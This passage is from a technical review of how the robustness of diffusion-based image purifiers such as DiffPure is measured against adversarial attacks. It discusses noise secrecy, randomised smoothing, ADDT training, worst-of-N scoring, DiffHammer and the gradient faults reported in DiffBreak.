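The same thing happened with random perturbations, so the effect was not specific to attacks. The purifier reduced the distance only for much larger perturbations, from 4.0 to 3.8 and from 16.1 to 9.3.

The distribution of attacked images moved closer to that of clean images, as Nie and colleagues' theorem predicts. A purifier can replace an image with a different natural-looking one, which brings the distributions closer while moving the image further from the clean original. Of the purifiers that Liu and Wei compared, DDIM brought the distributions closest together and was the least robust once they fixed the noise.

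They then separated the effect of the noise from the effect of the input. They made 50 randomly perturbed copies of each of 50 images and purified every copy under 50 random seeds. The copies of an image started at an average distance of about 1.0 from their centre. Purifying them all with the same noise reduced this distance to 0.24, but purifying one copy with different noise produced results at an average distance of 3.28 from their centre. The noise caused about 170 times as much variance as the perturbations.

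Their description of a purifier f with fixed noise ξ is a first-order approximation around the clean image x:

f_ξ(x + δ) ≈ f_ξ(x) + J_ξ δ

Here δ is the perturbation and J_ξ is the matrix of derivatives of the whole purification. The noise determines where the clean image lands, f_ξ(x), and J_ξ determines how much of the perturbation remains. The singular values of J_ξ are the factors by which it stretches or shrinks different directions. Over 90% of them were below 0.25, and only 1.3%, about 40 of 3,072, were above 1.

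An attacker who knows the noise can look for those few directions. Random perturbations kept 23% of their length on average after purification, but PGD perturbations made for the particular noise draw kept 99% when the attack succeeded and 80% when it failed.

| Attack on the CIFAR-10 purifier | Robust accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| Noise fixed and known | 23.7 |
| Noise fixed during the attack, different when tested | 77.4 |
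| New noise at every step, no averaging | 71.9 |
| New noise at every step, average of 15 purifications | 59.3 |

Perturbations made for one noise draw were nearly useless on another, where accuracy was 77.4%, compared with about 86% on clean images. Drawing new noise at each step improved the attack even without averaging, as expected from Gao and colleagues' argument, and averaging improved it further.

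The 59.3% and 23.7% accuracies are probably both too high. Liu and Wei used 40 steps, each a thirtieth of the perturbation limit, so no pixel value could move more than 1.33 times the limit during the attack. Many pixel values that started in the wrong direction could not have reached the opposite limit. This may explain why their result with known noise is higher than the 16.80% that Yiming Liu and colleagues found using fewer but much longer steps on a similar purifier. On ImageNet, with a limit of 4/255, fixing the noise lowered accuracy from 63.7% to 29.5%, but Liu and Wei could run only BPDA on those images, so the 29.5% is also a loose upper estimate.

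Liu and Wei call EOT a transfer attack because it optimises an image against the average of many purifiers and then tests it on one. They consider it suboptimal because its perturbations had a correlation of only 0.17 with those computed using known noise. EOT is suboptimal compared with what an attacker who knows the noise can do, but the average over draws is the right target for an attacker who doesn't know it.

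Their figures support the defenders here. Perturbations made for two different draws had an average correlation of 0.08. If every pair of draws has this correlation, the average over infinitely many draws can have a correlation of only √0.08, or about 0.29, with the best direction for any one draw. More computation cannot raise this figure, because the attacker doesn't know which noise will be drawn. The limit applies to directions near a given image, so it doesn't give a robust accuracy, but it explains why better averaging stopped helping.

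EOT may still miss some adversarial examples for a different reason. It raises the average loss, but single-draw accuracy depends on how often the label is wrong. An image with a very large loss on a few draws and a small loss on the rest has a high average loss but is rarely misclassified. Liu and Wei mention a related problem in a footnote, that the average loss differs from the loss of the average prediction.

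### Compression as a source of robustness

Liu and Wei attribute the 23.7% robustness that remained when the attacker knew the noise to purification shrinking the space around each image. This in effect puts a smaller limit on the attacker's perturbation by the time the image reaches the classifier. They compared purifiers by compression rate, the share of a random perturbation's length that survives purification.

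| Purifier | Compression rate, random perturbations | Compression rate, successful attacks | Robust accuracy, known noise (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Denoising only, no initial noise | 0.195 | 0.864 | 34.9 |
| DDPM | 0.231 | 0.989 | 23.7 |
| DDIM | 0.281 | 0.815 | 10.9 |

Robustness was higher when the compression rate for random perturbations was lower, and results for different noise levels fell close to the same S-shaped curve. With the DDPM purifier, robust accuracy under known noise rose from 0.1% with 10 noising steps to 23.7% with 100 and 39.5% with 200. More noise also lowers clean accuracy, because the purifier more often turns an image into one from a different class. Liu and Wei suspected that vanishing or exploding gradients began to affect the attack beyond 200 steps.

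The compression rate is attractive as a quick check because it needs no gradients. But in the table, DDIM compressed the perturbations from successful attacks the most and was still the least robust, which weakens the explanation. The rate for random perturbations may predict robustness because both depend on the amount and kind of noise, not because an attack's perturbation shrinks by that factor.

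### When predictions stop varying

Gao and colleagues also argued that random defences face a trade-off between robustness and invariance. A model is invariant to a defence's randomness if its prediction is the same for every draw. In that case W(x′, ξ) does not depend on ξ, the two sides of the inequality above are equal, and secrecy gives no protection. Developers want stable predictions on clean images, so they train the model on randomised inputs or take a majority vote, and both reduce the variation that the protection depends on.

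Gao and colleagues proved a version of this for a one-dimensional problem. The two classes are −1 and +1, and an input x is its class plus Gaussian noise of variance 1. The classifier returns the sign of x, and the attacker can move x by up to 1. The defence adds a random number with mean 1 and variance 1, and retraining shifts the decision boundary to match. They measure robust accuracy only on inputs the classifier got right before the attack. The last column, which follows from their formulas, gives it for all inputs.

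| Classifier | Clean accuracy (%) | Robust accuracy among inputs it got right (%) | Robust accuracy among all inputs (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 84.1 | 59.4 | 50.0 |
| Random defence, before retraining | 71.1 | 70.4 | 50.0 |
| Random defence, after retraining | 76.0 | 65.8 | 50.0 |
| After retraining, with majority vote | 84.1 | 59.4 | 50.0 |

By their measure, the random defence gains eleven points, then loses some in retraining and the rest in the vote. By the measure used to test purifiers, it never gains anything and only lowers clean accuracy.

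At the attack strength in the example, randomness neither helps nor hurts. If the attacker can move x by 2, the undefended classifier gets 15.9% of inputs right and the retrained random defence gets 24.0% right. If the attacker can move x by only 0.5, the figures are 69.1% and 63.8%, so randomness hurts. Random noise pushes some inputs across the boundary in each direction, so it helps on balance once the attack has moved most inputs to the wrong side. A CIFAR-10 classifier with 0% accuracy under attack is an extreme case of this. The majority vote still removes the whole gain.

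The example leaves out what seems to protect purifiers most, which is that the best attack directions for two noise draws are almost unrelated. The example has one dimension, so the only attack direction is the same whatever the noise, and an attacker gains nothing from knowing the random numbers. The theorem therefore does not show that a purifier's randomness is useless, and the fall from 47.27% to 16.80% when the attacker knows the noise is evidence that it helps. A purifier can also give stable predictions on clean images while its predictions on attacked images still vary, because an attacked image usually lies nearer to a decision boundary.

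According to Yiming Liu and colleagues, Gao and colleagues thought that DiffPure's noising step adds robustness by reducing invariance, and that denoising undermines this robustness by restoring the invariance. The tests with known noise don't fit this explanation well for random denoising, because the noise added during denoising protected more than the noise added at the start.

Yiming Liu and colleagues did observe the trade-off in a purifier. Adding an extra random correction to each of DiffPure's denoising steps raised robust accuracy from 55.96% to 59.77% but lowered clean accuracy from 89.26% to 85.25%.

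In a talk on the paper, Gao acknowledged that random defences make black-box attacks harder, but called such defences unpromising overall. *Randomness in ML Defenses Helps Persistent Attackers and Hinders Evaluators* (2023) recommends avoiding randomness wherever possible, partly because it helps attackers who can try the same image repeatedly.

### What randomised smoothing proves

Randomness can give a mathematical guarantee, but a much smaller one than the robustness measured for purifiers. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter's method of randomised smoothing (2019) adds Gaussian noise of standard deviation σ to many copies of an image, classifies each copy, and returns the most common label. If the right label comes up with probability p > ½, no perturbation with a Euclidean length below

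R = σ · Φ⁻¹(p)

can change the answer. Φ⁻¹(p) is the point below which a standard normal variable falls with probability p, for example 1.28 for p = 0.9 and 2.33 for p = 0.99.

The theorem holds whatever happens to the image after the noise is added, so it also covers a version of DiffPure that purifies each image many times and takes a vote. At t* = 0.1, DiffPure's initial noising is equivalent to adding noise with σ = 0.34 on the diffusion model's scale, where pixel values run from −1 to 1. An image labeled correctly in 99% of runs is safe from perturbations of length up to 0.79, or 0.40 on the usual scale from 0 to 1. This is a little below the limit of 0.5 that Nie and colleagues used for ℓ2 attacks.

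The guarantee falls far short of the ℓ∞ limit. An attack that moves every pixel value by 8/255 has a length of 3.48 on the model's scale, so a guarantee against it would need Φ⁻¹(p) to be above 10. With p = 0.99, the guarantee covers changes of only up to 1.8/255 per pixel value. Even if all 100,000 purifications of an image gave the right label, we could be 99.9% confident only that p is at least 0.99993, which extends the guarantee to 3.0/255. At the speed Nie and colleagues measured, running those purifications one after another would take twelve days.

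The guarantee also applies only to the vote over many random draws. DiffPure, as tested, draws one sample and returns its label, which Yiming Liu and colleagues describe as the main difference between purification and smoothing. Averaging over many draws can flatten the loss landscape, but the landscape for a single draw may still have steep directions. Liu and Wei point out that other researchers have used diffusion models as denoisers inside randomised smoothing and obtained useful guarantees. DiffPure's accuracy at 8/255 has no such guarantee, and the only evidence that its randomness helps comes from testing it against attacks.

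### Training the purifier to remove perturbations

If a purifier's robustness comes mostly from noise hidden from the attacker, it should be possible to improve how well the purifier removes perturbations. Yiming Liu and colleagues tried to do so with Adversarial Denoising Diffusion Training (ADDT), which fine-tunes the diffusion model on noise chosen to mislead a classifier. *ADBM* uses a different training method for the same purpose.

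Each round of ADDT has two parts. In the first, the classifier and diffusion model stay fixed. The algorithm adds noise to a training image, denoises it in a single step, classifies the result, and adjusts the noise to increase the classifier's loss, repeating this five times. In the second, the diffusion model learns to recover the clean image from the noised one.

Raw adversarial perturbations don't look like the Gaussian noise that a diffusion model is trained to remove. ADDT therefore draws new Gaussian numbers and arranges them so that the largest number goes where the perturbation is largest, the second largest where it is second largest, and so on. It mixes these numbers with ordinary random noise, giving them a weight of at most 0.3. When Yiming Liu and colleagues trained on ordinary ℓ∞ perturbations instead, the model was slightly more robust to ℓ∞ attacks, but it was somewhat less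 robust to ℓ2 attacks and generated worse images.

The table shows the effect on three purifiers under attacks of 8/255. Fine-tuning the DDPM and DDIM models took about 12 hours on four graphics cards.

| Purifier | Clean accuracy (%) | 20 steps, 10 purifications (%) | 200 steps, 20 purifications (%) | Known noise (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DDPM | 85.94 | 47.27 | 41.02 | 16.80 |
| DDPM with ADDT | 85.64 | 51.46 | 46.19 | 39.16 |
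| DiffPure | 89.26 | 55.96 | 48.93 | 22.76 |
| DiffPure with ADDT | 89.94 | 62.11 | 55.76 | 51.63 |
| EDM | 86.43 | 62.50 | – | 13.33 |
| EDM with ADDT | 86.33 | 66.41 | – | 32.94 |

ADDT raised accuracy by four to seven points when the noise was secret and by 20 to 29 points when the attacker knew it. With this training, DiffPure lost only about four points when the attacker learned the noise, compared with the stronger of the two secret-noise attacks. So the training seems to have replaced much of the protection that came from secrecy with real removal of perturbations. Accuracy under secret noise probably rose much less because the two kinds of protection overlap. An image that the purifier handles correctly under known noise no longer needs the secrecy.

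The gain depended on the classifier's guidance. Fine-tuning the DDPM on clean images left its robust accuracy at 47.27%, and training it on noise chosen to increase the reconstruction error gave 46.97%. A diffusion model trained with one classifier also protected other classifiers, including a vision transformer, about three to eight points better than the original model did.

Known-noise accuracy is still an upper estimate, and training against a classifier's gradient may weaken the 20-step attack as well as improve the purifier. Yiming Liu and colleagues did not report a longer known-noise attack on the trained models. The improvement also nearly disappeared on larger images. On ImageNet, with a perturbation limit of 4/255 and a ResNet-101 classifier, ADDT raised robust accuracy from 46.92% to 48.02% under the short attack and from 35.31% to 35.83% under the long one. Running the long attack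 on 1,024 images took about seven days on eight graphics cards.

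## Counting repeated purifications, 2023–2024

Most of the DiffPure scores so far come from purifying each attacked image once and checking the label. DiffPure is used this way, but its purification is random, so the same image can get a different label on another run, and an attacker who fails may be able to submit it again. In 2023 and 2024, two research groups tested randomised defences against attackers who get several tries. Under the same attack, allowing ten tries instead of one lowered DiffPure's score by 20 points or more.

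### Four ways to score the same images

Suppose a researcher attacks S test images and purifies each attacked image N times. Let Aᵢⱼ be 1 if the defence mislabels image j on purification i, and 0 otherwise. Let p be the probability that the defence mislabels a given image on one random purification. The table gives four measures of robust accuracy and the probability that the image counts as a failure under each.

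| Measure | Robust accuracy | Chance that the image counts as lost |
|---|---|---|
| Single-draw | 1 − (1/S) Σⱼ A₁ⱼ | p |
| Average over N | 1 − (1/NS) Σⱼ Σᵢ Aᵢⱼ | Loses a fraction p on average |
| Worst-of-N | 1 − (1/S) Σⱼ maxᵢ Aᵢⱼ | 1 − (1 − p)ᴺ |
| Majority vote of K | 1 − (1/S) Σⱼ Vⱼ | At most the chance of more than K/2 mislabels, for odd K |

Vⱼ is 1 if the most common label over K purifications of image j is wrong. The last entry is an upper bound because votes for wrong labels may split between several classes, so the right label can win with fewer than half the votes.

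An attack's success rate depends on how repeated purifications are counted, even when the image and gradients stay the same. If the defence mislabels an image with probability 0.3 on each purification, an attack judged on one purification succeeds 30% of the time. If a single mislabel in ten purifications counts as a success, the rate rises to 1 − 0.7¹⁰, or about 97%. If the defence instead takes a majority vote over eleven purifications, the attack needs at least six mislabels, which happens about 8% of the time.

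| Mislabels per draw (%) | Lost if any of ten draws counts (%) | Lost under a majority of eleven (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9.6 | 0.0 |
| 10 | 65.1 | 0.03 |
| 30 | 97.2 | 7.8 |
| 50 | 99.9 | 50.0 |
| 70 | Over 99.9 | 92.2 |

Voting helps the defence only while p is below one half. It also changes the defence itself, whereas the other measures only change how the researcher counts. Eleven purifications run one after another take almost two minutes per image at the speed Nie and colleagues measured. Retries can still succeed, because each vote uses fresh noise. If an attacker can submit an image with p = 0.3 ten times, the probability that a vote over eleven purifications fails at least once is up to 56%.

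A single purification draw gives little information about one image, but the errors partly cancel over a test set. The randomness of purification gives single-draw accuracy a standard deviation of at most 2.2 points on 512 images and at most 6.3 points on 64. *Memory Efficient Full-gradient Attacks (MEFA) Framework for Adversarial Defense Evaluations* (2026) describes single-draw scores as highly unstable, even when the attack averages 20 purifications per gradient.

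Single-draw accuracy also doesn't show how failures are spread across images, even on a larger test set. If defence A always mislabels the same 30% of images and defence B mislabels every image 30% of the time, both score 70% on a single draw. Against an attacker with ten tries, A scores 70% and B scores 2.8%. With a majority vote over eleven purifications, A stays at 70% and B rises to about 92%.

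No image can change the average by more than 1/S, so Kassis and colleagues are mistaken in their separate objection that a few fragile images can dominate it. But the average does not distinguish A from B either.

### The persistent attacker

Lucas, Jagielski and colleagues argue against random defences in *Randomness in ML Defenses Helps Persistent Attackers and Hinders Evaluators*. They consider an attacker who sees only the label and submits the same input repeatedly, needing just one mislabel. They call this threat the "Nag Factor", a term from research on children who keep asking for something until their parents give in.

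A random defence that labels an image correctly with probability c survives N tries with probability cᴺ. If the defender fixes the random numbers in advance, the defence gives the same answer every time, so further tries are useless. Averaged over the possible choices of fixed numbers, it is right with probability c, which is never less than cᴺ. Lucas and colleagues state this inequality for every image separately, but it holds only on average, because a particular choice of fixed numbers may make the defence fail on a given image at the first try.

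To measure the effect, they classified 100,000 noisy copies of each CIFAR-10 test image and grouped the results into votes, as randomised smoothing does. Accuracy with fixed noise stayed the same however often the attacker tried, but with fresh noise it fell below that level as the number of tries grew, even when each vote used 100 copies.

Lucas and colleagues also argued that randomness contributes little to the white-box robustness of random defences. Under PGD, smoothing with fixed noise was as robust as smoothing with fresh noise once each vote used about five copies. A purifier based on an energy model, which scores how natural an image looks, was almost equally robust with either kind of noise. Under attack, DiffPure kept 88% accuracy with fresh noise, 67% with one fixed seed and 83% when it alternated between two seeds. With three seeds, its accuracy matched the original. They concluded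 that most of DiffPure's robustness comes from the denoising.

The conclusion about DiffPure is weak. The 88% accuracy is only a point below the 89.02% that Nie and colleagues measured on clean images, so the attack hardly worked against the original defence and its result is little evidence of what a good attack would do. Lucas and colleagues also treat the initial noise as DiffPure's only source of randomness, but DiffPure draws new noise at every denoising step. In the later full-gradient test by Yiming Liu and colleagues, DiffPure lost more than half of its robust accuracy when the attacker knew the noise.

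Their argument that randomness hinders evaluators has better support. Without randomness, a researcher can check a gradient attack by brute force, trying every point on a grid in a few chosen directions. On a deterministic defence known to mask gradients, grid search broke 95% of the images that any method could break, while one run of PGD broke 63%. On an undefended classifier, the figures were 98% and 92%.

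### Vulnerable and resistant draws

*DiffHammer* (Wang, Fu and colleagues, 2024) combined repeated scoring with a new attack. Wang and colleagues assume that the noise draws for each image fall into two groups. The vulnerable group is the largest set of draws on which a single perturbation succeeds. In the remaining, resistant group, either no perturbation works or each draw needs a different one. EOT averages the gradients from both groups. They call the resulting conflict a "gradient dilemma".

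A one-dimensional example shows how averaging the loss over random draws can fail. Suppose an attacker can change one number by r, anywhere from −1 to 1. On 60% of draws the defence fails if r is above 0.5, and on the other 40% it fails if r is below −0.5. Let the loss be −(r − 1)² on the 60% and −(r + 1)² on the 40%. The average loss is highest at r = 0.2, where the defence never fails. An attacker who ignored the 40% would choose r = 1 and succeed on 60% of draws.

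Wang and colleagues prove a more general result for two groups of draws whose losses each have a single peak, provided that the peaks are far enough apart. They don't show how often real images meet these conditions. The failure also depends on the loss being a poor stand-in for the success rate. In the example, an attacker who maximised the share of draws on which the defence fails would choose r = 1 without sorting the draws into groups.

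Their attack, also called DiffHammer, estimates the groups again at every step:

1. Purify the current image ten times, classify the results, and compute the gradient of the loss at each purified image. This does not require backpropagation through the purifier.
2. Use these gradients to predict how a shift of the purified images would change each loss, and find the one shift that should fool as many of the ten as possible.
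3. Give each purification a weight qᵢ between 0 and 1, the predicted chance that this shift fools it. A high weight marks a draw as probably vulnerable.
4. Add up the ten gradients using these weights.
5. Pick the purification whose own best one-step perturbation should do the most damage across all ten, and backpropagate the weighted sum through that purification only.
6. Mix the result with the gradient from the previous step and pass it to APGD, which updates the image.

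The procedure is a form of expectation–maximisation, which alternates between guessing the hidden groups and optimising as if the guess were right. If all the draws are vulnerable, every weight is 1 and the attack becomes ordinary EOT.

Wang and colleagues call the fifth step gradient grafting. It replaces

Σᵢ qᵢ Jᵢᵀ gᵢ  with  Ĵᵀ Σᵢ qᵢ gᵢ

where gᵢ is the gradient at the i-th purified image, Jᵢ is the matrix of derivatives of that purification, and Ĵ is the matrix for the chosen one. The attack still runs the purifier forwards ten times but backpropagates through it once instead of ten times. Unlike BPDA, grafting uses a real matrix, though for nine of the ten gradients it comes from a different noise draw.

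This shortcut weakened the attack only slightly in practice, although Liu and Wei's finding that perturbations made for different draws are almost unrelated gives some reason to doubt it. Backpropagating through all ten purifications lowered DiffPure's average accuracy by 3.5 points, but each step took about ten times as long. When Wang and colleagues kept the weights but skipped the purifier's derivatives, average accuracy was 27.4 points higher, at about 70%. Accuracy under plain BPDA was 70.74%, so the weights barely strengthened the attack without a gradient through the purifier.

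### The ten-draw results

Wang and colleagues tested each defence on 512 CIFAR-10 images with a WideResNet-70-16 classifier and a perturbation limit of 8/255. Each attack ran for up to 150 steps in three restarts, with ten purifications per step. DiffPure took 20 denoising steps, and the attack used a surrogate with ten steps. Kassis and colleagues later found errors in the gradient code and repeated the tests. The table gives the accuracies Wang and colleagues reported. DMI is a method for making adversarial examples that also fool unseen classifiers, and here it is adapted to unseen noise draws.

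| Attack | DiffPure, average (%) | DiffPure, worst-of-ten (%) | GDMP, average (%) | GDMP, worst-of-ten (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 90.98 | 76.56 | 93.26 | 83.79 |
| BPDA | 70.74 | 36.72 | 80.57 | 51.95 |
| Adjoint | 58.61 | 32.03 | 57.66 | 40.43 |
| DiffAttack | 57.60 | 33.79 | 52.83 | 37.70 |
| PGD | 52.73 | 31.05 | 49.41 | 36.91 |
| DMI | 45.64 | 25.20 | 43.40 | 32.42 |
| DiffHammer | 42.54 | 22.66 | 41.64 | 27.54 |

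For DiffPure, the counting method affected measured accuracy more than the gradient did. Switching from BPDA to PGD lowered average accuracy by 18 points, while switching from the average to the worst of ten lowered accuracy by 34 points under BPDA and 22 under PGD. Worst-of-ten accuracy differs by less than six points between BPDA and PGD. Ten tries make up for much of the weakness of a poor gradient, because an image that fools the defence on a fifth of draws has an 89% chance of fooling it at least once in ten.

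Part of the worst-of-ten loss occurs even without an attack. DiffPure mislabelled 23% of clean images at least once in ten draws, so a fair baseline for its worst-of-ten score is 76.56%, not 90.98%. On CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes, a similar purifier had an average accuracy of 53.18% and a worst-of-ten accuracy of 26.52% on clean images. In such a case, the worst-of-ten score mostly reflects unstable predictions.

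DiffHammer reduced DiffPure's average accuracy ten points further than PGD did, and it came within 10% of the best result after 20 steps, while PGD did not get that close in 150. But PGD was a weak baseline. Average and single-draw accuracy have the same expected value, and earlier full-gradient attacks on DiffPure with the same classifier had already reduced accuracy to between 44.5% and 45.8%. DiffHammer's 42.54% is two or three points lower, which is within the sampling error of 512 images. DMI reached 45.64% without sorting the draws into groups. DiffHammer's clearest advantage on CIFAR-10 is therefore its speed.

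The evidence for the two groups is also limited. Wang and colleagues showed that gradients from the vulnerable and resistant draws point in different directions, but their algorithm had already used gradients to assign draws to the two groups. They did not isolate the effect of the selection by testing their attack with equal weights and everything else unchanged. The best support comes from ImageNette, a set of ten easily classified ImageNet classes. With a perturbation limit of 4/255, DiffPure's average accuracy on 256 images was 38.36% under DiffHammer and 54.30% under PGD.

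They also tested the likelihood-maximisation stage of Chen and colleagues' defence in front of an ordinary classifier. Chen and colleagues had measured 71.68% robust accuracy with BPDA. In the new test, average robust accuracy was 55.27% under BPDA, 17.99% under PGD with gradients through the optimisation, and 16.15% under DiffHammer. The change in gradient accounts for nearly all of the drop from BPDA to DiffHammer.

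Adding DiffPure to an adversarially trained classifier reduced its robust accuracy from 60.0% to an average of 51.75–53.65%, depending on the attack, and to about 35% in the worst of ten draws.

### How many draws, and when to count them

If the attacker gets M tries, the quantity to estimate for each image is (1 − p)ᴹ, the chance that every try fails. Wang and colleagues proved that N test purifications allow an unbiased estimate only if N is at least M, because the expected value of any estimate from N draws is a polynomial in p of degree at most N, and (1 − p)ᴹ has degree M. With N = M = 10, the unbiased estimate is 100% if all ten labels were right and 0% otherwise. With N = 20 and M still 10, a single mislabel gives an estimate of 50%, because a random ten of the 20 draws would leave out the mislabeled one half the time.

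With fewer draws than tries, the natural estimate is too high on average. In the worked example, a single draw suggests a 70% chance of surviving ten tries, but the true chance is 2.8%. This matters for DiffPure because the attack succeeded on 46.3% of images in some but not all of the ten draws. Wang and colleagues estimate that using one draw overstates robustness by 17.9 percentage points. They report 41.7% for one draw and 59.6% for ten, which only makes sense if these are attack success rates.

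Counting can also understate robustness. The published DiffHammer algorithm scores an image at every step and returns the lowest robustness it recorded. Suppose the defence mislabels an image 5% of the time at each of 150 steps. At some step, it will probably mislabel three of the ten purifications by chance, giving a recorded accuracy of 70%, while a fresh test would give about 95%. The worst-of-ten score falls even further, because a single mislabel in up to 1,500 draws counts the image as a failure. If the tables follow this rule, they understate how robust the defence is when an attacker gets ten tries with the final image.

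The MEFA tests support the same conclusion. The researchers saved the final attacked images and purified them again in a separate run. This took 27 seconds per image for an energy-based defence, compared with 13 minutes for a standard evaluation. For images from DiffAttack, robust accuracy in the separate run was substantially higher than the accuracy recorded during the attack. *Keep It Real* (2025) gives three scores for one attack on a nine-step diffusion purifier. Accuracy averaged 28.1% over the second half of the 100 attack steps and was 21.9% at its lowest, and the estimate of worst-case robustness was 14.1%.

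### When can an attacker try again?

The main objection to worst-of-N scoring is that many attackers get only one or a few tries. Any defence that sometimes errs at random will score zero given enough tries, so a worst-of-N score means little unless N is a realistic number of tries.

Filters for spam, phishing and illegal images are the clearest cases where attackers can try as often as they like, because, as Kassis and colleagues point out, these systems often keep no record of earlier attempts. *Using Randomness to Improve Robustness of Machine-Learning Models Against Evasion Attacks* (Yang, 2018) proposed randomness to protect spam filters and intrusion detectors. *A Dynamic-Adversarial Mining Approach to the Security of Machine Learning* (2018) simulated an attacker who submits each probe several times and discards those with inconsistent answers. This made the attack 16.7% more successful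 against a randomised defender.

Even for these filters, the right measure depends on what the attacker wants. Someone trying to upload one banned image needs only one success, so worst-of-N accuracy is the right measure. A spammer sending a million messages cares about the share that gets through, which average accuracy measures.

Wang and colleagues give the example of a laboratory face-recognition login that allows five attempts, which limits N to 5. An image with p = 0.3 would still get in 83% of the time, but one with p = 0.05 would get in only 23% of the time. If the first failure locks the account or alerts a guard, the right measure is single-draw accuracy, which is about 45% for DiffPure under full-gradient attacks.

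Fixing the noise, as Lucas and colleagues recommend, stops an attacker from benefiting from repeated tries. But an attacker who learns the noise can then attack a deterministic system, which results from Yiming Liu and colleagues suggest is much easier. A defender could instead compute the noise from the image and a secret key, so that identical images always get the same answer. The attacker could then get a new draw of the noise by changing one pixel value by a single level.

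## DiffBreak: repairing the gradient code and testing again, 2024–2026

Wang and colleagues had shown how much stricter counting lowers DiffPure's score. Kassis and colleagues argued that the gradients in that work were also wrong, as were those in every earlier attack that used checkpointing, which saves the images between denoising steps and recomputes the rest. They rewrote the gradient code as DiffGrad and repeated the main tests of DiffPure and GDMP. Under their strictest way of counting, DiffPure kept 17.19% accuracy on CIFAR-10 and GDMP kept 7.03%.

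Kassis and colleagues first posted *DiffBreak* in November 2024, presented it at the NeurIPS conference in 2025 and revised it again in February 2026. In their May 2025 abstract, they blamed "incorrect gradients" and "gradient flaws" in earlier work. They changed these phrases to "inaccurate gradients" and "gradient mismatches" in the conference version.

### Faults in the gradient code

Kassis and colleagues measured the effect of each fault by purifying one CIFAR-10 image and computing its gradient with and without the repair. The table gives the relative error, which is the length of the difference between the two gradients divided by the length of the correct one.

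| Fault | Repair in DiffGrad | Measured effect |
|---|---|---|
| Each gradient averages too few purifications | Purify up to 128 copies at once | Spread between repeated gradients falls until about 64 copies |
| Forward and backward runs use slightly different times | Use the same number format in both | Error above 90% from t* = 0.03, about 100% at t* = 0.1 |
| The rerun uses a different convolution routine | Force the same routine | Error of 0.007% |
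| The rerun draws new noise | Record the random numbers and replay them | No separate measurement |
| A surrogate mixes two step sizes | Use the long steps in both directions | Error of about 100% with steps twice as long |

Earlier attacks had averaged each gradient over 10 to 20 purifications, and standard attack software ran them one after another. DiffGrad runs them in parallel on the graphics card. One purification with its gradient takes about 17 seconds, so 128 in a row would take 36 minutes, but a single batch of 128 takes 53 seconds. To find out how many purifications are needed, Kassis and colleagues computed 20 separate gradients for each number of purifications and measured how much the gradients differed.

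Averaging too few purifications is a weakness of the attack more than a mistake in the code. PGD smooths out much of the noise over many small steps, and *ADBM* reports no clear gain from averaging 40 purifications instead of 20. Kassis and colleagues averaged only ten in their main CIFAR-10 tests, partly to match Wang and colleagues and partly to save time.

The mismatch in times comes from rounding. The software library that solves DiffPure's equation converts the starting time into a PyTorch number and repeatedly subtracts the step length. If the checkpointing code does the same subtraction with an ordinary Python number, it rounds differently, and each denoising step happens at a slightly different time in the two runs.

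This inaccuracy seems too small to ruin the gradient. With PyTorch's default 32-bit numbers, 100 subtractions shift the time by less than a thousandth of one denoising step, and a network that varies smoothly with time would hardly respond to that. Kassis and colleagues write that the inaccuracies accumulate, but they don't show how. Three groups had also used checkpointing to bring DiffPure down to between 44.5% and 46.9%, which they could hardly have done with useless gradients. So the fault can't have been severe in every implementation, though it may be in some.

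The 100% error doesn't imply that the faulty gradient is nearly orthogonal to the correct one, although Kassis and colleagues conclude that it does. Two gradients of equal length differ by 141% if they are at right angles and by 100% if they are 60 degrees apart. If their entries are roughly normally distributed, about two-thirds of the signs agree at 60 degrees, and PGD uses only the signs.

The two faults in reproducing the forward run matter less for DiffPure. cuDNN, the NVIDIA library that computes convolutions, may pick a different routine when the code reruns a step, which changes the last digits of the result. An error of 0.007% could flip the sign only of gradient entries close to zero. Drawing new noise during the rerun does not affect DiffPure's gradient if the code saves the image before every step, but it can matter for purifiers that use random numbers to guide the denoising.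 DiffGrad also includes the gradient through GDMP's guidance, which earlier attacks had ignored.

The last fault is in Wang and colleagues' code. A surrogate should use the same few long steps forwards and backwards. According to Kassis and colleagues, the code ran the purifier forwards with its normal short steps, saved those images, and backpropagated through them as if the steps had been long. Kassis and colleagues give the two step lengths as 0.01 and 0.02. Wang and colleagues describe 20 denoising steps and a ten-step surrogate, which would mean 0.005 and 0.01, but the ratio is the same.

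The measured error of about 100% is weaker evidence against the surrogate than it appears, because Kassis and colleagues don't state that both gradients used the same random path, as they do for the tests of times and guidance. If the correct version drew different noise, a large difference would be normal, since Liu and Wei found that perturbations made for two different draws were almost unrelated.

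To check DiffGrad, Kassis and colleagues compared every recomputed image with the saved one and found exact matches at all time steps. This is a good test because, when the rerun reproduces the forward run exactly, automatic differentiation gives the gradient of the purification that took place. The evidence does not include an attack with only one repair switched off, which would show how many points of robust accuracy each fault accounted for.

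### How precise the scores are

Every accuracy figure in *DiffBreak* comes from 256 test images, half as many as most earlier evaluations of DiffPure used. One image changes a score by 0.39 percentage points. The margin of sampling error is about six points either way for a score near 50%, and between four and five for a score near 17%.

Kassis and colleagues report no error bars for these scores, citing the computing time. At 17 seconds per step, a 100-step attack on 256 images would take five days on one graphics card if no image was misclassified early. They chose to test more classifiers, purifiers and attacks on fewer images, which is sensible for finding large effects but leaves many smaller differences unsettled.

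### One draw per image

Kassis and colleagues first used the usual test, which purifies the final attacked image once. With a WideResNet-28-10 classifier, robust accuracy was 48.05% for DiffPure and 19.53% for GDMP. They compared these figures with 62.11% for DiffPure, from *Towards Understanding the Robustness of Diffusion-Based Purification*, and 24.53% for GDMP, from Lee and Kim's surrogate attack. The 62.11% came from an attack that used checkpointing, so they took the 14-point difference as confirmation that that attack's gradients were faulty.

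The attacks differed in other ways, though. The table compares four attacks on DiffPure with the same classifier. AutoAttack consists of several attacks, and the table gives counts for only one of them.

| Attack | Gradient | Steps × purifications per step | Purifications differentiated | Images | Robust accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yiming Liu and colleagues, AutoAttack | Full | 20 × 10 | 200 | 1,024 | 62.11 |
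| Yiming Liu and colleagues, PGD | Full | 200 × 20 | 4,000 | 1,024 | 48.93 |
| Lee and Kim, PGD | Surrogate | 200 × 20 | 4,000 | 512 | 46.84 |
| Kassis and colleagues, AutoAttack | Full | 10 × 128 | 1,280 | 256 | 48.05 |

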